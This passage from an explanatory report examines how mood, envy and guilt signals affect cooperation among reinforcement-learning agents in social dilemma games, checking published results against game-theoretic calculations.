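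In Cleanup, the evolved signals are closest to something like pleasure in the group's good fortune, if they resemble an emotion at all. The evolved weights in W were mostly positive, for the agent's own rewards as well as for the others', so a single sum rises when anyone does well. The signals are not obviously guilt or envy, because both depend on a gap between what the agent has and what others have, which the sum does not measure. Agents with this signal did about as well as agents with hand-set guilt and envy, so cooperation in Cleanup does not seem to require any one of these emotions.

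## What does a mood add to a learning agent?

The signals in the previous section were part of the agents' rewards, so they changed what the agents were trying to achieve. A mood can leave the reward unchanged and instead affect, for example, how far back an agent looks when forecasting or how readily it tries a different action.

Unlike an emotion, a mood changes slowly and is not directed at any one event or partner. It is a rough summary of how things have been going, which the agent carries from one encounter to the next. This could be useful among strangers, where an agent has no record of its partner to react to. But it could also spread the effects of one bad encounter to agents who had no part in it. If a partner cheats an agent, anger would make the agent defect against that partner, but a bad mood could also make it defect against the next one.

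### A mood from 0 to 100

Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Mood Modelling within Reinforcement Learning*, added a mood to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. Sarsa moves the value Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. (Q-learning uses the best action available next.) The mood m lies between 0 and 100, with low numbers for bad moods, and after each game it changes to

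m + (p − μ) + (μ − k × |μ − μ′|), where k = (100 − m)/100

p is the payoff the agent has just received, μ is its average payoff so far, and μ′ is its opponent's average. The first bracket compares the new payoff with the agent's average. The second contains a fairness penalty borrowed from an economic model of envy and guilt. The penalty is the same whether the agent is ahead or behind, but it has more weight in a bad mood, since k is 0.75 at a mood of 25 and 0.25 at a mood of 75.

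The two μ terms outside the penalty cancel, so the mood changes by p − k × |μ − μ′|. For example, an agent might have a mood of 50 and an average payoff of 2, and its opponent an average of 3. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, the agent's mood rises by 2.5 if both cooperate and falls by 0.5 if the opponent exploits it. No payoff in the game is negative, so the mood falls only when the fairness penalty exceeds the payoff. Even mutual defection raises it by about one point if the two averages are similar. The penalty also shrinks as the mood improves, so a mood near 100 will stay there almost whatever happens.

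The mood affects learning through memory. An agent stores up to 20 recent payoffs for each action and replaces the forecast Q(s′, a′) with the mean of the latest ones. At a mood of 25 it averages the latest 75% of them, and at a mood of 75 only the latest 25%. Collenette and colleagues based this on evidence that people in bad moods think longer about a problem, while people in good moods respond more instinctively. The replacement also shortens the agent's horizon. With their discount factor of 0.95, an ordinary Sarsa value sums payoffs far into the future, whereas the moody agent adds the latest payoff to 0.95 times the average payoff of a single round.

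Mood also affects exploration. Normally an agent takes the action with the higher value 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. The chance of switching rises when an agent in a good mood (above 70) is about to defect, or when one in a bad mood (below 30) is about to cooperate.

### Seventy agents in an arena

Collenette and colleagues simulated 70 agents walking at random around a small arena. Whenever two agents came close and had a clear line of sight, they played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma or, in other runs, the Stag Hunt. The arena reset every ten minutes, but the agents kept their memories and learned values. The runs continued until the mix of outcomes settled.

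In the anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents could not tell opponents apart, plain Sarsa learners cooperated with each other in 1.7% of encounters. With the memory but no mood effect on exploration, the share was 8.4%. Collenette and colleagues attribute this small gain to the short memory, which lets agents adapt faster to what the others are doing. The share rose steadily as they strengthened mood's effect on exploration, reaching 78.9% at the strongest setting, 0.8. Mutual defection fell from 76.5% under plain Sarsa to 1.4%.

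Recognising opponents raised mutual cooperation among plain Sarsa agents from 0.017 to 0.211, but lowered it among the agents with the strongest mood effect from 0.789 to 0.632. Collenette and colleagues explain that an agent that can recognise a defector responds to that defector alone instead of turning against everyone, so defection spreads less. Cooperation also spreads less, because each pair has to establish it separately. Letting agents also observe an opponent's mood made almost no difference (0.623).

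### How much of the gain is the exploration rule?

Memory accounts for less than a tenth of the gain from 0.017 to 0.789. The rest appeared only when a good mood could overturn a decision to defect. A short calculation suggests that the agents could have produced this larger part of the gain without learning anything about cooperation.

Collenette and colleagues write only that a good mood increases the chance of switching. Suppose the strength of the mood effect is added to the normal 10%. At a strength of 0.6, an agent that has learned to prefer defection would then cooperate 70% of the time when in a good mood. If all agents independently behave this way, both agents cooperate in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of encounters and both defect in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The table compares this calculation with the measured results for the anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma.

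| Strength of mood effect | Cooperation by an agent that prefers defection | Mutual cooperation, calculated | Mutual cooperation, measured | Mutual defection, calculated | Mutual defection, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (memory only) | 10% | 0.01 | 0.084 | 0.81 | 0.486 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.144 | 0.49 | 0.386 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.297 | 0.25 | 0.197 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.49 | 0.499 | 0.09 | 0.089 |
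| 0.8 | 90% | 0.81 | 0.789 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| Varies with mood | 60% (at a mood of 100) | 0.36 | 0.366 | 0.16 | 0.149 |

In the bottom row, the effect grows stronger as mood improves, reaching 0.5 at a mood of 100, which arguably makes this the purest version of the model. It produced less than half as much mutual cooperation as the strongest fixed setting. The results are what one would expect if nearly every agent's mood rose to the maximum and stayed there.

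At the weaker settings the agents cooperated more than the calculation predicts, so some of them had probably learned to prefer cooperation. At 0.6 the results match the calculation closely enough to suggest that almost none had. At 0.8 preferences no longer matter, because an agent in a good mood cooperates 90% of the time whether it prefers cooperation (given the normal 10% chance of switching) or defection. A program that cooperated at random 90% of the time would do about as well. The calculation does not cover the games with recognisable opponents, where the agents with the strongest mood effect cooperated less than 90% of the time.

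The mood looks more useful in the Stag Hunt. In this version, each agent gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating is better on average once partners cooperate more than half the time. With a mood effect of 0.6, even agents that prefer defection cooperate 70% of the time, so the others have a reason to learn cooperation. They apparently did, because mutual cooperation reached 0.804, close to the 0.81 expected of agents that prefer cooperation and switch 10% of the time. With an effect of 0.4, where the calculated rate of cooperation is exactly half, mutual cooperation reached only 0.313. A good mood can therefore get a population past the point where cooperation becomes the better choice. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such point, so the rule has to keep overriding what the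 agents have learned.

The cooperation also depends partly on where the researchers set zero on the payoff scale. The game has no negative payoffs. Subtracting 3 from every payoff would leave the dilemma unchanged, because only the differences between payoffs matter to a player choosing an action. But mutual defection would then lower the mood by at least 2 points each time instead of raising it, and agents' moods would soon drop below 30, where the rule encourages defection. A mood that responded only to the difference between a payoff and the agent's average would avoid this problem.

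The experiment did not include a group of agents that reconsider defection at the same rate regardless of mood. If the calculation is right, such agents would cooperate just as much. Mood would be useful if it made exploited agents stop cooperating, but it rarely can because moods are near their maximum. Collenette (2020), in *Simulated Emotions and Mood as part of Decision Making*, found that moody agents were not evolutionarily stable, meaning that agents with another strategy could invade the population because the moody agents' cooperation may not be returned.

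### Spite towards the next partner

A bad mood in the model above comes mostly from poor or unequal payoffs. Psychologists have studied how people react to such payoffs using the ultimatum game. One player offers another a share of some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often reject small offers, even though a small amount is better than nothing. One explanation is that they are punishing the proposer for breaking a norm of fairness.

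*Social Value Orientation and Integral Emotions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri, 2023) describes experiments that do not fit this explanation well. Straub and Murnighan found that people sometimes rejected small offers without knowing the total, so they could not have known whether the split was unfair. They were just as likely to reject when they did not know that another participant had made the split. Pillutla and colleagues found that people who had spitefully rejected an offer were more likely to act spitefully in later games against new partners. In the "wounded pride" model, such spite is a direct emotional response to a bad outcome. It looks much like a mood because it lowers the person's own payoff and can be directed at anyone they meet next.

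Collins and colleagues call their agents' emotional state an "integral emotion", psychologists' term for an emotion arising from the decision at hand. In this report's terms it is closer to a mood, because it carries over to later partners. The agents do not learn. Each has a fixed social value orientation. By default, selfish agents maximize their own score, cooperative agents maximize both players' combined score, and altruistic agents maximize the other player's score. The emotional state has a value of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and it rises one step when the agent reaches its goal and falls one step when it misses. At 0 the agent follows its orientation, at 0.5 or −0.5 it has a 50% chance of following an emotional policy instead, and at 1 or −1 it always follows the emotional policy.

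With the positive policy, the agent proposes the trade that leaves the two players' scores closest together, and with the negative policy, it proposes the one that puts it furthest ahead. If the options are 8 for itself and 7 for its partner, or 6 and 2, an agent in a negative state chooses 6 and 2, giving up two points to increase its lead from one to four. The positive policy can also be wasteful, since neither policy takes the total into account. An agent in a positive state would choose 5 each over 8 and 7.

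Collins and colleagues tested the agents in Colored Trails, a bargaining game on a 4 by 4 board of coloured tiles. Two players try to reach the same goal, and each move onto a tile uses up a chip of that tile's colour. One player proposes an exchange of chips, and the other can only accept or refuse, as in an ultimatum game but with more possible offers. A player that uses three chips and has one left scores 10 if it reaches the goal and 5.5 if it doesn't. Societies of 300 agents played for 1,000 time steps, with new random pairs at every step.

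The measure of inequality in the table is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the agents' scores divided by their mean. Lower numbers mean more equal scores.

| Society | Mean score, fixed orientations | Mean score, with emotion | Inequality, fixed orientations | Inequality, with emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic and cooperative | 16.30 | 15.75 | 0.149 | 0.051 |
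| Altruistic and selfish | 15.26 | 15.46 | 0.481 | 0.108 |
| Cooperative and selfish | 16.30 | 15.82 | 0.108 | 0.044 |
| All three | 15.86 | 15.66 | 0.324 | 0.085 |

Emotion never significantly raised the mean score, although Collins and colleagues had expected it to. In the two societies where half the agents were cooperative, it lowered the score by about 3%, probably because cooperative agents maximise the joint score without emotion and the emotional policies interrupt them. In the other two societies, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

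Inequality, however, fell by 59–78%. In the society of altruists and selfish agents, the altruists' mean score rose from 7.9 to 13.8, while the selfish agents' fell from 22.6 to 17.1. Collins and colleagues explain that altruists miss their goals, enter a negative state and start seeking an advantage, whereas selfish agents succeed and become more accommodating. Altruists therefore gain from spite, even though they may direct it at other altruists.

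A simpler explanation is that emotion makes the agents more alike. If an agent reached its goal half the time at random, its state would spend equal time at each of the five values, and the emotional policies would govern 60% of its decisions. A higher or lower success rate would raise that figure. Agents with different orientations would then spend most of the simulation following the same two policies, so it is not surprising that their scores converge. In *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Collins (2025) describes the idea as diluting the effects of particular orientations. A good comparison would be agents that switched to the emotional policies just as often, but at random. If their scores were nearly as equal, responding to success and failure would add little to equality.

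### A fast emotional network and a slow deliberative one

The agents of Collins and colleagues follow their emotions without evaluating whether they should. In work published with the 2026 European Conference on Multi-Agent Systems (EUMAS), Pavlyuchenkov and Gubanov gave their agents a second system that can oppose the emotional one. The details below come from a Russian press article, Naked Science's *Выиграть — не значит быть довольным* ("Winning does not mean being satisfied").

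After each round, the agent appraises the outcome in four ways:

- payoff: where its payoff lies in the range of payoffs it could have received
- fairness: how close the two players' payoffs are, after adjusting for their ranges
- relationship: how well or badly the partner has just treated it
- safety: how much it lost compared with the best reply to the partner's move

The same outcome can score well in one respect and badly in another. An agent that exploits a cooperator, for instance, gets the highest payoff but the lowest fairness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the safety appraisal also rates mutual cooperation as less safe than being exploited, because it compares the agent's payoff with what the best reply would have earned. With the payoffs used in this report, an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0 instead of 1, a loss of 1, while an agent in mutual cooperation gets 3 instead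 of 5, a loss of 2. The appraisal is meant to measure vulnerability, but here it also measures a missed chance to exploit the other agent.

The agent then compares the appraisals with their previous levels. This idea comes from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The changes determine how pleasant the event was, how intensely the agent reacts and which of the four values it attends to. They also alter its mood and fatigue. An "internal state" score combines the agent's mood with how well its values are satisfied, and subtracts its fatigue.

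Two neural networks, both trained by reinforcement learning, choose the next action. The fast one proposes an impulsive action and estimates the strength of the emotion. If the emotion exceeds a threshold, which is lower for a tired agent, the agent acts on the impulse. Otherwise the slow network can accept the proposal, overrule it or direct attention to another value. *On the rationality of emotion* (Moffat, 2015) earlier used a fast-and-slow design to reproduce people's apparently irrational behaviour in the ultimatum game. In the new model, the slow network learns to improve the agent's internal state as well as the payoff, so the mood does become part of what the agent pursues.

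Pavlyuchenkov and Gubanov tested emotional agents, rational agents, hybrids that combine emotion with rational calculation, and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat in three repeated games. Each pairing played 200 rounds, 20 times. In one mode the appraisals fed into the agents' state, while in the control mode the program recorded them but did not use them directly to update the state.

In the comparison of agent types, giving agents the appraisals as input cut the share of rounds with a negative internal state from 47.1% to 21.3% and raised the average state of a pair from −0.154 to +0.240. Average pair payoff rose much less, from 75.5% to 79.0% of each game's benchmark. As with a guilt penalty, only the payoff shows whether the agents played better, because the researchers defined the internal state partly from the appraisals and trained the slow network to raise it. Naked Science similarly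 says that the results describe the model's internal measures and do not prove any resemblance to human emotion.

The gain of 3.5 percentage points is also an average over several kinds of agent and game, and some of the individual results were poor. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. Pairs of hybrid agents agreed in only about 28% of rounds, which is worse than the 50% expected if both players chose at random. Pairs playing tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, agreed in every round, but a tit-for-tat pair that starts with the same choice will always repeat it.

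Hybrid agents did better than the purely emotional agent against a partner that always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The hybrids' cooperation fell from 18.2% in the first third of an episode to 3.0% in the last, while the emotional agent's rose slightly, from 37.9% to 42.4%. With the payoffs used here, cooperating with this partner lowers an agent's payoff by 1 each time, so the hybrids' average payoff would rise from about 0.82 to 0.97 a round while the emotional agent's would fall from 0.62 to 0.58. The slow network presumably accounts for most of this difference. Whether the mood contributes anything is unknown, but Pavlyuchenkov and Gubanov plan to study the appraisals, the mood and the fatigue separately.

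## How do envy and guilt change a social dilemma on paper?

The fairness penalty in Collenette and colleagues' mood formula and the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents both come from an economic model of envy and guilt. In simple games with known payoffs, one can work out the effects of the envy and guilt penalties before any agent starts learning. Guilt can make cooperation worthwhile, while envy makes it riskier unless the players can punish one another.

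### Two penalties

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people behave fairly in some experiments and selfishly in others. They assumed that some people care only about their own payoff, while others also dislike unequal outcomes. If n players receive payoffs x₁ to xₙ, the utility of player i is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − (αᵢ/(n − 1)) Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − (βᵢ/(n − 1)) Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

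The α term is envy, which adds up how far ahead each richer player is. The β term is guilt, which adds up how far behind each poorer player is. Dividing by n − 1 stops the penalties from growing with group size. For example, a player with α = 1 and β = 0.5 who gets 5 while two others get 8 and 1 loses 1.5 to envy and 1 to guilt, which leaves a utility of 2.5. The gap of 7 between the other two players doesn't affect this player's utility.

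Guilt in this sense requires only having more than someone else, even by luck, whereas some evolutionary models tie guilt to having done harm.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They base this on a study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, whose subjects ranked pairs of payoffs for themselves and another person. The subjects strongly disliked being behind, and many also disliked being ahead, though less strongly.

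They also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1. With two players, handing over a dollar closes the gap by two dollars, so a richer player with β = 0.5 doesn't care whether they keep the dollar or give it away. At β = 1, the player would be willing to throw the dollar away to reduce their lead, which seems implausible. Keeping β below 1 also rules out, at least in a single game, the wasteful response to guilt described earlier, in which an agent gives up reward without benefiting anyone else. The envy weight α has no upper limit. A poorer player with α = 4 would pay a dollar to reduce the other's payoff by $1.25.

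### What people do in experiments

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and a responder can refuse the offer, leaving both with nothing. Fehr and Schmidt collected 875 offers from earlier studies and found that 71% gave the responder between 40% and 50% of the money. About 4% were very low, mostly below 20%, and hardly any exceeded half. The pattern was similar in Indonesia with stakes worth three months' income.

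Envy explains the refusals. A responder offered a share s below one half gets a utility of s − α(1 − 2s) by accepting and 0 by refusing, and therefore refuses if

s < α/(1 + 2α)

With α = 1, the responder refuses any offer below a third. The threshold approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it, so the responder always accepts an even split.

Proposers with β above 0.5 offer half because they prefer to. Those with a lower β offer as little as they expect the responder to accept, which may still be close to half. A generous offer can therefore come from guilt or from concern that an envious responder would reject a lower one.

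In the dictator game, the other player has to accept whatever the dictator gives, so the dictator has no reason to fear refusal. In one study, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. These gifts are evidence of generosity, but the in-between amounts contradict the formula. With a guilt penalty proportional to the gap, a dictator should give half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Fehr and Schmidt suggest a penalty that rises more steeply as the gap widens, which would produce gifts in between but make the model more complicated.

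In a public goods game, each of n players decides how much of an endowment to contribute to a common pool. Every unit contributed pays *a* units to each player, including the contributor, with *a* between 1/n and 1. A contribution benefits the group but costs the contributor 1 − *a* per unit. Across the experiments in Fehr and Schmidt's table, 73% of 1,042 subjects contributed nothing in the final round. But when Fehr and Gächter let players pay to reduce one another's payoffs, about 80% contributed everything in the final round. The same subjects mostly contributed little when they couldn't punish. Selfish players would contribute nothing in either version, because punishing costs money and there are no later rounds in which they could earn it back.

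The model also has to account for cases where fairness disappears. Roth and colleagues let nine proposers compete to make an offer to one responder, and within five or six rounds the responder was getting almost everything. Fehr and Schmidt show that this happens whatever the players' α and β. Inequity aversion matters when a single player can reduce the inequity, but here a proposer who refuses to bid higher loses to another bidder and the outcome is still unequal.

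### The Prisoner's Dilemma with envy and guilt

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used in this report, mutual cooperation and mutual defection create no inequality. If one player exploits the other, the payoffs are 5 and 0, so the gap is 5. The exploiter loses 5β to guilt and the victim loses 5α to envy. This gives a player the following utilities.

| Own choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
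|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −5α |
| Defect | 5 − 5β | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 5 − 5β, so cooperating is better if β > 0.4. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields at best 0, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium however strong the players' envy (α) or guilt (β). If both players have β above 0.4, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, and the dilemma becomes a game of trust like the Stag Hunt.

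How much trust a player needs depends on envy. If a player expects the other to cooperate with probability p, cooperating has an expected utility of 3p − 5α(1 − p), and defecting has one of (5 − 5β)p + (1 − p). Cooperating is better when

(5β − 2)p > (1 + 5α)(1 − p)

The left side is the gain from cooperating with a cooperator and the right side is the loss from cooperating with a defector, each multiplied by its probability. For β above 0.4, solving for p gives

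p > (1 + 5α)/(5α + 5β − 1)

With β = 0.6, this becomes p > (1 + 5α)/(2 + 5α).

| Envy α (with β = 0.6) | Cooperate if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | 4/5 |
| 1 | 6/7 |

The row with α = 0 is only a limiting case, because it breaks the model's assumption that envy is at least as strong as guilt. Under the model's assumptions, the required probability is always above 2/3 and approaches 2/3 as α and β both approach 1. Envy only makes being exploited worse here, so the player needs to be more confident that the other will cooperate before taking the risk.

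Fehr and Schmidt used results from ultimatum games to choose a rough distribution of preferences, in which 40% of people have β = 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or less. With this distribution, at most 40% of strangers would ever cooperate in the game above. Even the guiltiest players cooperate only if they think their partner is more than 80% likely to do the same, so players who knew the distribution would all defect.

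Moving in turn solves this problem. If the second player sees the first one's choice and has β above 0.4, they will copy it. Even a selfish first player then cooperates, because cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who chose simultaneously. They also mention evidence that people contribute more when experimenters call the game the "community game" rather than the "Wall Street game". This fits the model if the name makes people more optimistic about the other player.

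### When envy makes punishment worthwhile

Envy becomes useful when players can punish one another after seeing who contributed. Suppose four players start with 20 units each, and every unit contributed returns 0.4 to each player. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32. If one player keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything, the three contributors end with 24 each and the defector ends with 44.

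Suppose a contributor can reduce the defector's payoff by 1 by giving up 0.2 of their own. Giving up 5 takes 25 from the defector and leaves both players with 19, whereas the defector would have earned 32 by contributing. Even selfish players will contribute if they expect this punishment, but a contributor may not be willing to give up the 5 in a game with no future rounds.

Let c be the cost of each unit of punishment and n the number of players, and suppose that only one contributor punishes. Each unit changes the punisher's utility in three ways:

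- The punisher pays c.
- The gap to the defector shrinks by 1 − c, which reduces envy by α(1 − c)/(n − 1).
- The punisher falls behind the other n − 2 contributors by c each, which adds α(n − 2)c/(n − 1) of envy.

Punishing is therefore worthwhile if

α(1 − c)/(n − 1) > c + α(n − 2)c/(n − 1)

Multiplying by n − 1 and collecting the terms with c gives

c < α/((n − 1)(1 + α))

With n = 4 and c = 0.2, this requires α above 1.5. At α = 2, for instance, the contributor's utility is about 10.7 if the defector goes unpunished and about 12.3 if the contributor spends 5 on punishment. At α = 1, the same punishment would lower the contributor's utility from 17.3 to 15.7. Since α/(1 + α) is always below 1, no lone punisher in a group of four will act if c is a third or more.

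Several punishers can share the work. If there are m of them, the condition of Fehr and Schmidt becomes

c < α/((n − 1)(1 + α) − (m − 1)(α + β))

A punisher now falls behind fewer of the contributors, and one who leaves the punishing to the others feels guilty for being ahead of them. In the same example with β = 0.6, two punishers each need an α of only about 0.8.

The punishers must also be willing to contribute themselves. A player who reduces a contribution by one unit while everyone else contributes fully gains 1 − a in money and loses β to guilt, so punishers need a β of at least 1 − a, or 0.6 here. The arrangement relies on people who have both emotions, because guilt keeps them from free-riding and envy makes their threat to punish credible.

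Without punishment, a single selfish player can ruin cooperation in such a group, because others who might have contributed would be too envious of the free-rider. If players can punish each other, one player with enough envy and guilt can sustain cooperation, though equilibria with low or zero contributions still exist. Fehr and Schmidt argue that players will settle on full contributions because that outcome is both equal and best for the group, but this is an assumption about how people coordinate and doesn't follow from the utility function.

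### Objections from economics

The formula depends only on payoffs, although people also care about why they received them. In Rabin's earlier model, people reward kind intentions and punish hostile ones. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment by Blount in which responders faced offers from either a proposer or a random device. Some refused unequal offers in both cases, which suggests that they disliked inequality itself, but responders demanded significantly more when a person had chosen the offer. Fehr and Schmidt reply that α and β can include a reaction to intentions, because people usually infer intentions from how unequal the result is. This works when someone chose the outcome, but an artificial agent with a fixed α would react as strongly to an accidental disadvantage as to a deliberate one.

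People may also want to raise the total payoff or help whoever is worst off. Suppose a player always gets 5 and chooses whether another player gets 5 or 9. An envious player chooses 5, and a player who cares about the total chooses 9. A player who cares only about the worst-off player is indifferent, since the lowest payoff is 5 either way. In *On Inequity Aversion*, Fehr and Schmidt (2009) accept that experiments by Charness and Rabin, Engelmann and Strobel, and others show that concern for the group's welfare matters. They defend their model as a simplification that is still easy to use and makes testable predictions.

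Altruism does not explain everything either. An altruist might give money away in the dictator game but would have no reason to refuse a low offer, since refusing hurts both players. In another rival theory, by Bolton and Ockenfels, people compare their own payoff with the group's average. Fehr and Schmidt object that under this theory a contributor could close the gap equally well by punishing another contributor, whereas real punishers mostly target defectors.

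The most heated dispute was over the distribution of α and β. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the research on inequity aversion as a case study in how experimental economists could be more rigorous. According to Fehr and Schmidt's 2009 reply, they objected that the ultimatum data do not determine a unique distribution, and that Fehr and Schmidt had changed the distribution in later papers. Fehr and Schmidt answer that they never claimed uniqueness and had called their comparison across games a crude first test. They say they reduced four types of people to two in the three later papers because the larger model was too tedious to solve, and that they used the same two types in each. In *Blaming the messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) call the critique deeply flawed and cite many supporting experiments. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked say that neither reply challenges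 the facts in their case study.

The choice of β = 0.6 shows why the dispute matters. Every proposer with β above 0.5 offers half, so the ultimatum data cannot distinguish 0.55 from 0.6. But the punishment experiment had a = 0.4, so Fehr and Schmidt's condition requires punishers with β of at least 0.6. With 0.6, they calculate that 61% of randomly chosen groups of four meet the condition, which they consider roughly consistent with the 80% of subjects who contributed everything. With 0.55, no group would meet it. The rough match is therefore weak evidence for the distribution, although the argument that envy can make punishment worthwhile does not depend on that distribution.

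A better test would measure a person's α and β in one game and use them to predict the same person's choices in another, as Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999. Designers of artificial agents don't have to measure α and β because they can set the values themselves, but they still need to test whether agents learn the behaviour that the formula predicts.

### From people to learning agents

In *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) gave learning agents the Fehr-Schmidt utility directly. Each agent keeps a bell curve over the amounts it could demand. In every round it tries both the middle of the curve and a random demand drawn from it, then shifts the curve towards the random demand if that demand gave more utility, or away from it if it gave less. In the two-player ultimatum game, a proposer learned how to divide 100 with a responder who followed a fixed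 rule. The proposer's α was 0.6 throughout.

| Guilt β | Can the responder refuse? | Predicted split | Learned split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | 50 / 50 | 50.1 / 49.9 |
| 0.3 | No | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 72.7 / 27.3 | 72.3 / 27.7 |

Guilt alone produces the even split in the top row. In the bottom row, the proposer's guilt is too weak to matter, and the responder gets a share only because its envy makes it refuse anything less. The proposer learned what the formula predicts, but the responder's rule came from the same formula, so the result tests the learning method more than the model of fairness.

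Learning was harder in the Nash bargaining game, where all agents state a demand at once and receive what they asked for only if the demands total 100 or less. If both of an agent's trial demands push the total over 100, both earn nothing, and the agent cannot tell which was closer to working. With the ordinary learning rule, two agents never maintained a valid agreement. De Jong and colleagues therefore limited the size of each adjustment and made agents lower their demands when both attempts failed. After that, two agents always reached and kept an agreement, at an average of about 48 each. It is unclear how much envy and guilt contributed to this even split, because the added rule itself pushes agents towards compromise and the study did not compare these agents with ones that valued only their own payoff.

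In *Human-inspired computational fairness*, De Jong and Tuyls (2010) then studied public goods games between pairs of neighbours in a network of up to 500 agents. Each agent could contribute up to 10, and the pair shared the pool after it was multiplied by 1.5. They replaced the full formula with a simpler one, the agent's own reward minus its partner's. This keeps something like envy but drops guilt, since an agent that is ahead is better off. An agent that earned less than its partner punished it with a probability of one tenth of the difference, and each punishment reduced the partner's reward by 3.

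This schedule is just strong enough to encourage larger contributions. The agent that contributes less loses 0.25 on each extra unit it contributes, after receiving its share of the pool, but its expected punishment falls by 0.3. Even a small increase therefore leaves it better off, which matters for agents that learn by trying small changes.

In one set of experiments, a third of the agents always contributed 10, a third started at 0 and a third at around 7. The average contribution rose to about 9, and rose further when agents could cut ties with partners who contributed less. Without the agents that always contributed 10, the population settled at about 7, the level of its most generous members at the start.

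These results show that punishment can teach independent learners to contribute, even if some start out contributing nothing. But de Jong and Tuyls fixed the probability of punishing in advance, and the agents learned only how much to contribute, so the experiments don't test whether envy would lead an agent to give up reward to punish others. Testing that requires agents that learn when to punish, as they can with the beam in Cleanup and Harvest. In those games, rewards also arrive at different times.

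## Do envious and guilty agents cooperate in games that unfold over time?

Fehr and Schmidt's envy and guilt penalties compare payoffs that all arrive at once. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents collect apples one at a time and have to learn when to clean, when to leave an apple alone and when to fire the beam. Hughes and colleagues adapted the penalties to these games and found that guilt led agents to clean the river in Cleanup, while envy stopped them from stripping the orchard in Harvest. So far, the Cleanup result has held up better than the Harvest result.

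### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

If one agent eats an apple at step 10 and another eats one at step 12, they have done equally well. But if they compared only their current rewards, the first would be ahead by 1 at step 10 and behind by 1 at step 12. Two agents that ate equally often would register envy or guilt over almost every apple.

Hughes and colleagues therefore had agents compare running totals in which old rewards gradually fade:

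eᵢ(t) = γλeᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is agent i's extrinsic reward at step t, γ is the discount factor and λ is a constant that sets how fast the total fades. Each agent can see everyone's total, and it learns from the subjective reward

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − (α/(N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

The published guilt term has a misprint: one total has the other agent's index instead of the agent's own. The version above follows the restatements by Mohamed and colleagues and by Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) in *Fairness over Equality*.

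If γλ is 0.975, the value that Wang and colleagues used for their evolved rewards in the same games, the first agent's total has decayed to 0.95 by step 12, when the second agent's total is 1, so the gap is only 0.05. An apple eaten 100 steps ago adds 0.08 to an agent's total, so agents compare their recent rewards rather than their whole histories.

The running total also changes what the weights mean. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. That β is much smaller than the 0.6 that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for their guiltiest people, but an apple stays in the total for many steps. With γλ = 0.975, it adds 1 + 0.975 + 0.975² and so on, which comes to 40. For an agent ahead of all the others, taking an apple worth 1 would bring a total guilt penalty of 0.05 × 40 = 2, or about 1.4 after discounting with γ = 0.99. The agent would do better to leave the apple,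 because the effective weight would be above 1, the limit that Fehr and Schmidt set for people.

### Two rooms and a button

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, a version of the same study with a long appendix, checked whether the penalties produce behaviour that resembles guilt and envy. They put two agents in separate rooms, where the only way to affect the other was to press a button. The three games were modelled on the dictator game:

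- Dictate apples: the left agent has all the apples and can send those it has not yet eaten to the other room.
- Give apples: the left agent has twice as many apples and can add some to the other room at no cost to itself.
- Take apples: the left agent again has twice as many, and the right agent can destroy those the left one has not yet collected.

A selfish agent gains nothing by pressing the button in any of these games, and agents without the penalties behaved accordingly. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often in the first two games, even in Dictate apples, where pressing it could only reduce their own extrinsic reward. Envious agents pressed it in Take apples, although they gained no apples by it. This suggests that the signals work somewhat like guilt and envy, at least in a setting where one action plainly changes the gap in rewards.

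### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

The main experiments used groups of five agents. Each agent learned separately with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), in which many copies of an agent play at once and contribute to the same learning. Hughes and colleagues compared plain A3C agents with groups in which some or all agents had guilt or envy. The plain agents failed in both games.

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents reached a large collective return, with two of the five consistently cleaning large amounts of waste. Envy did not produce this benefit. Hughes and colleagues explain that a guilty agent can reduce its lead by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for others to eat. The agent soon learns this by trial and error. An envious agent can fine whoever is eating, but the fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

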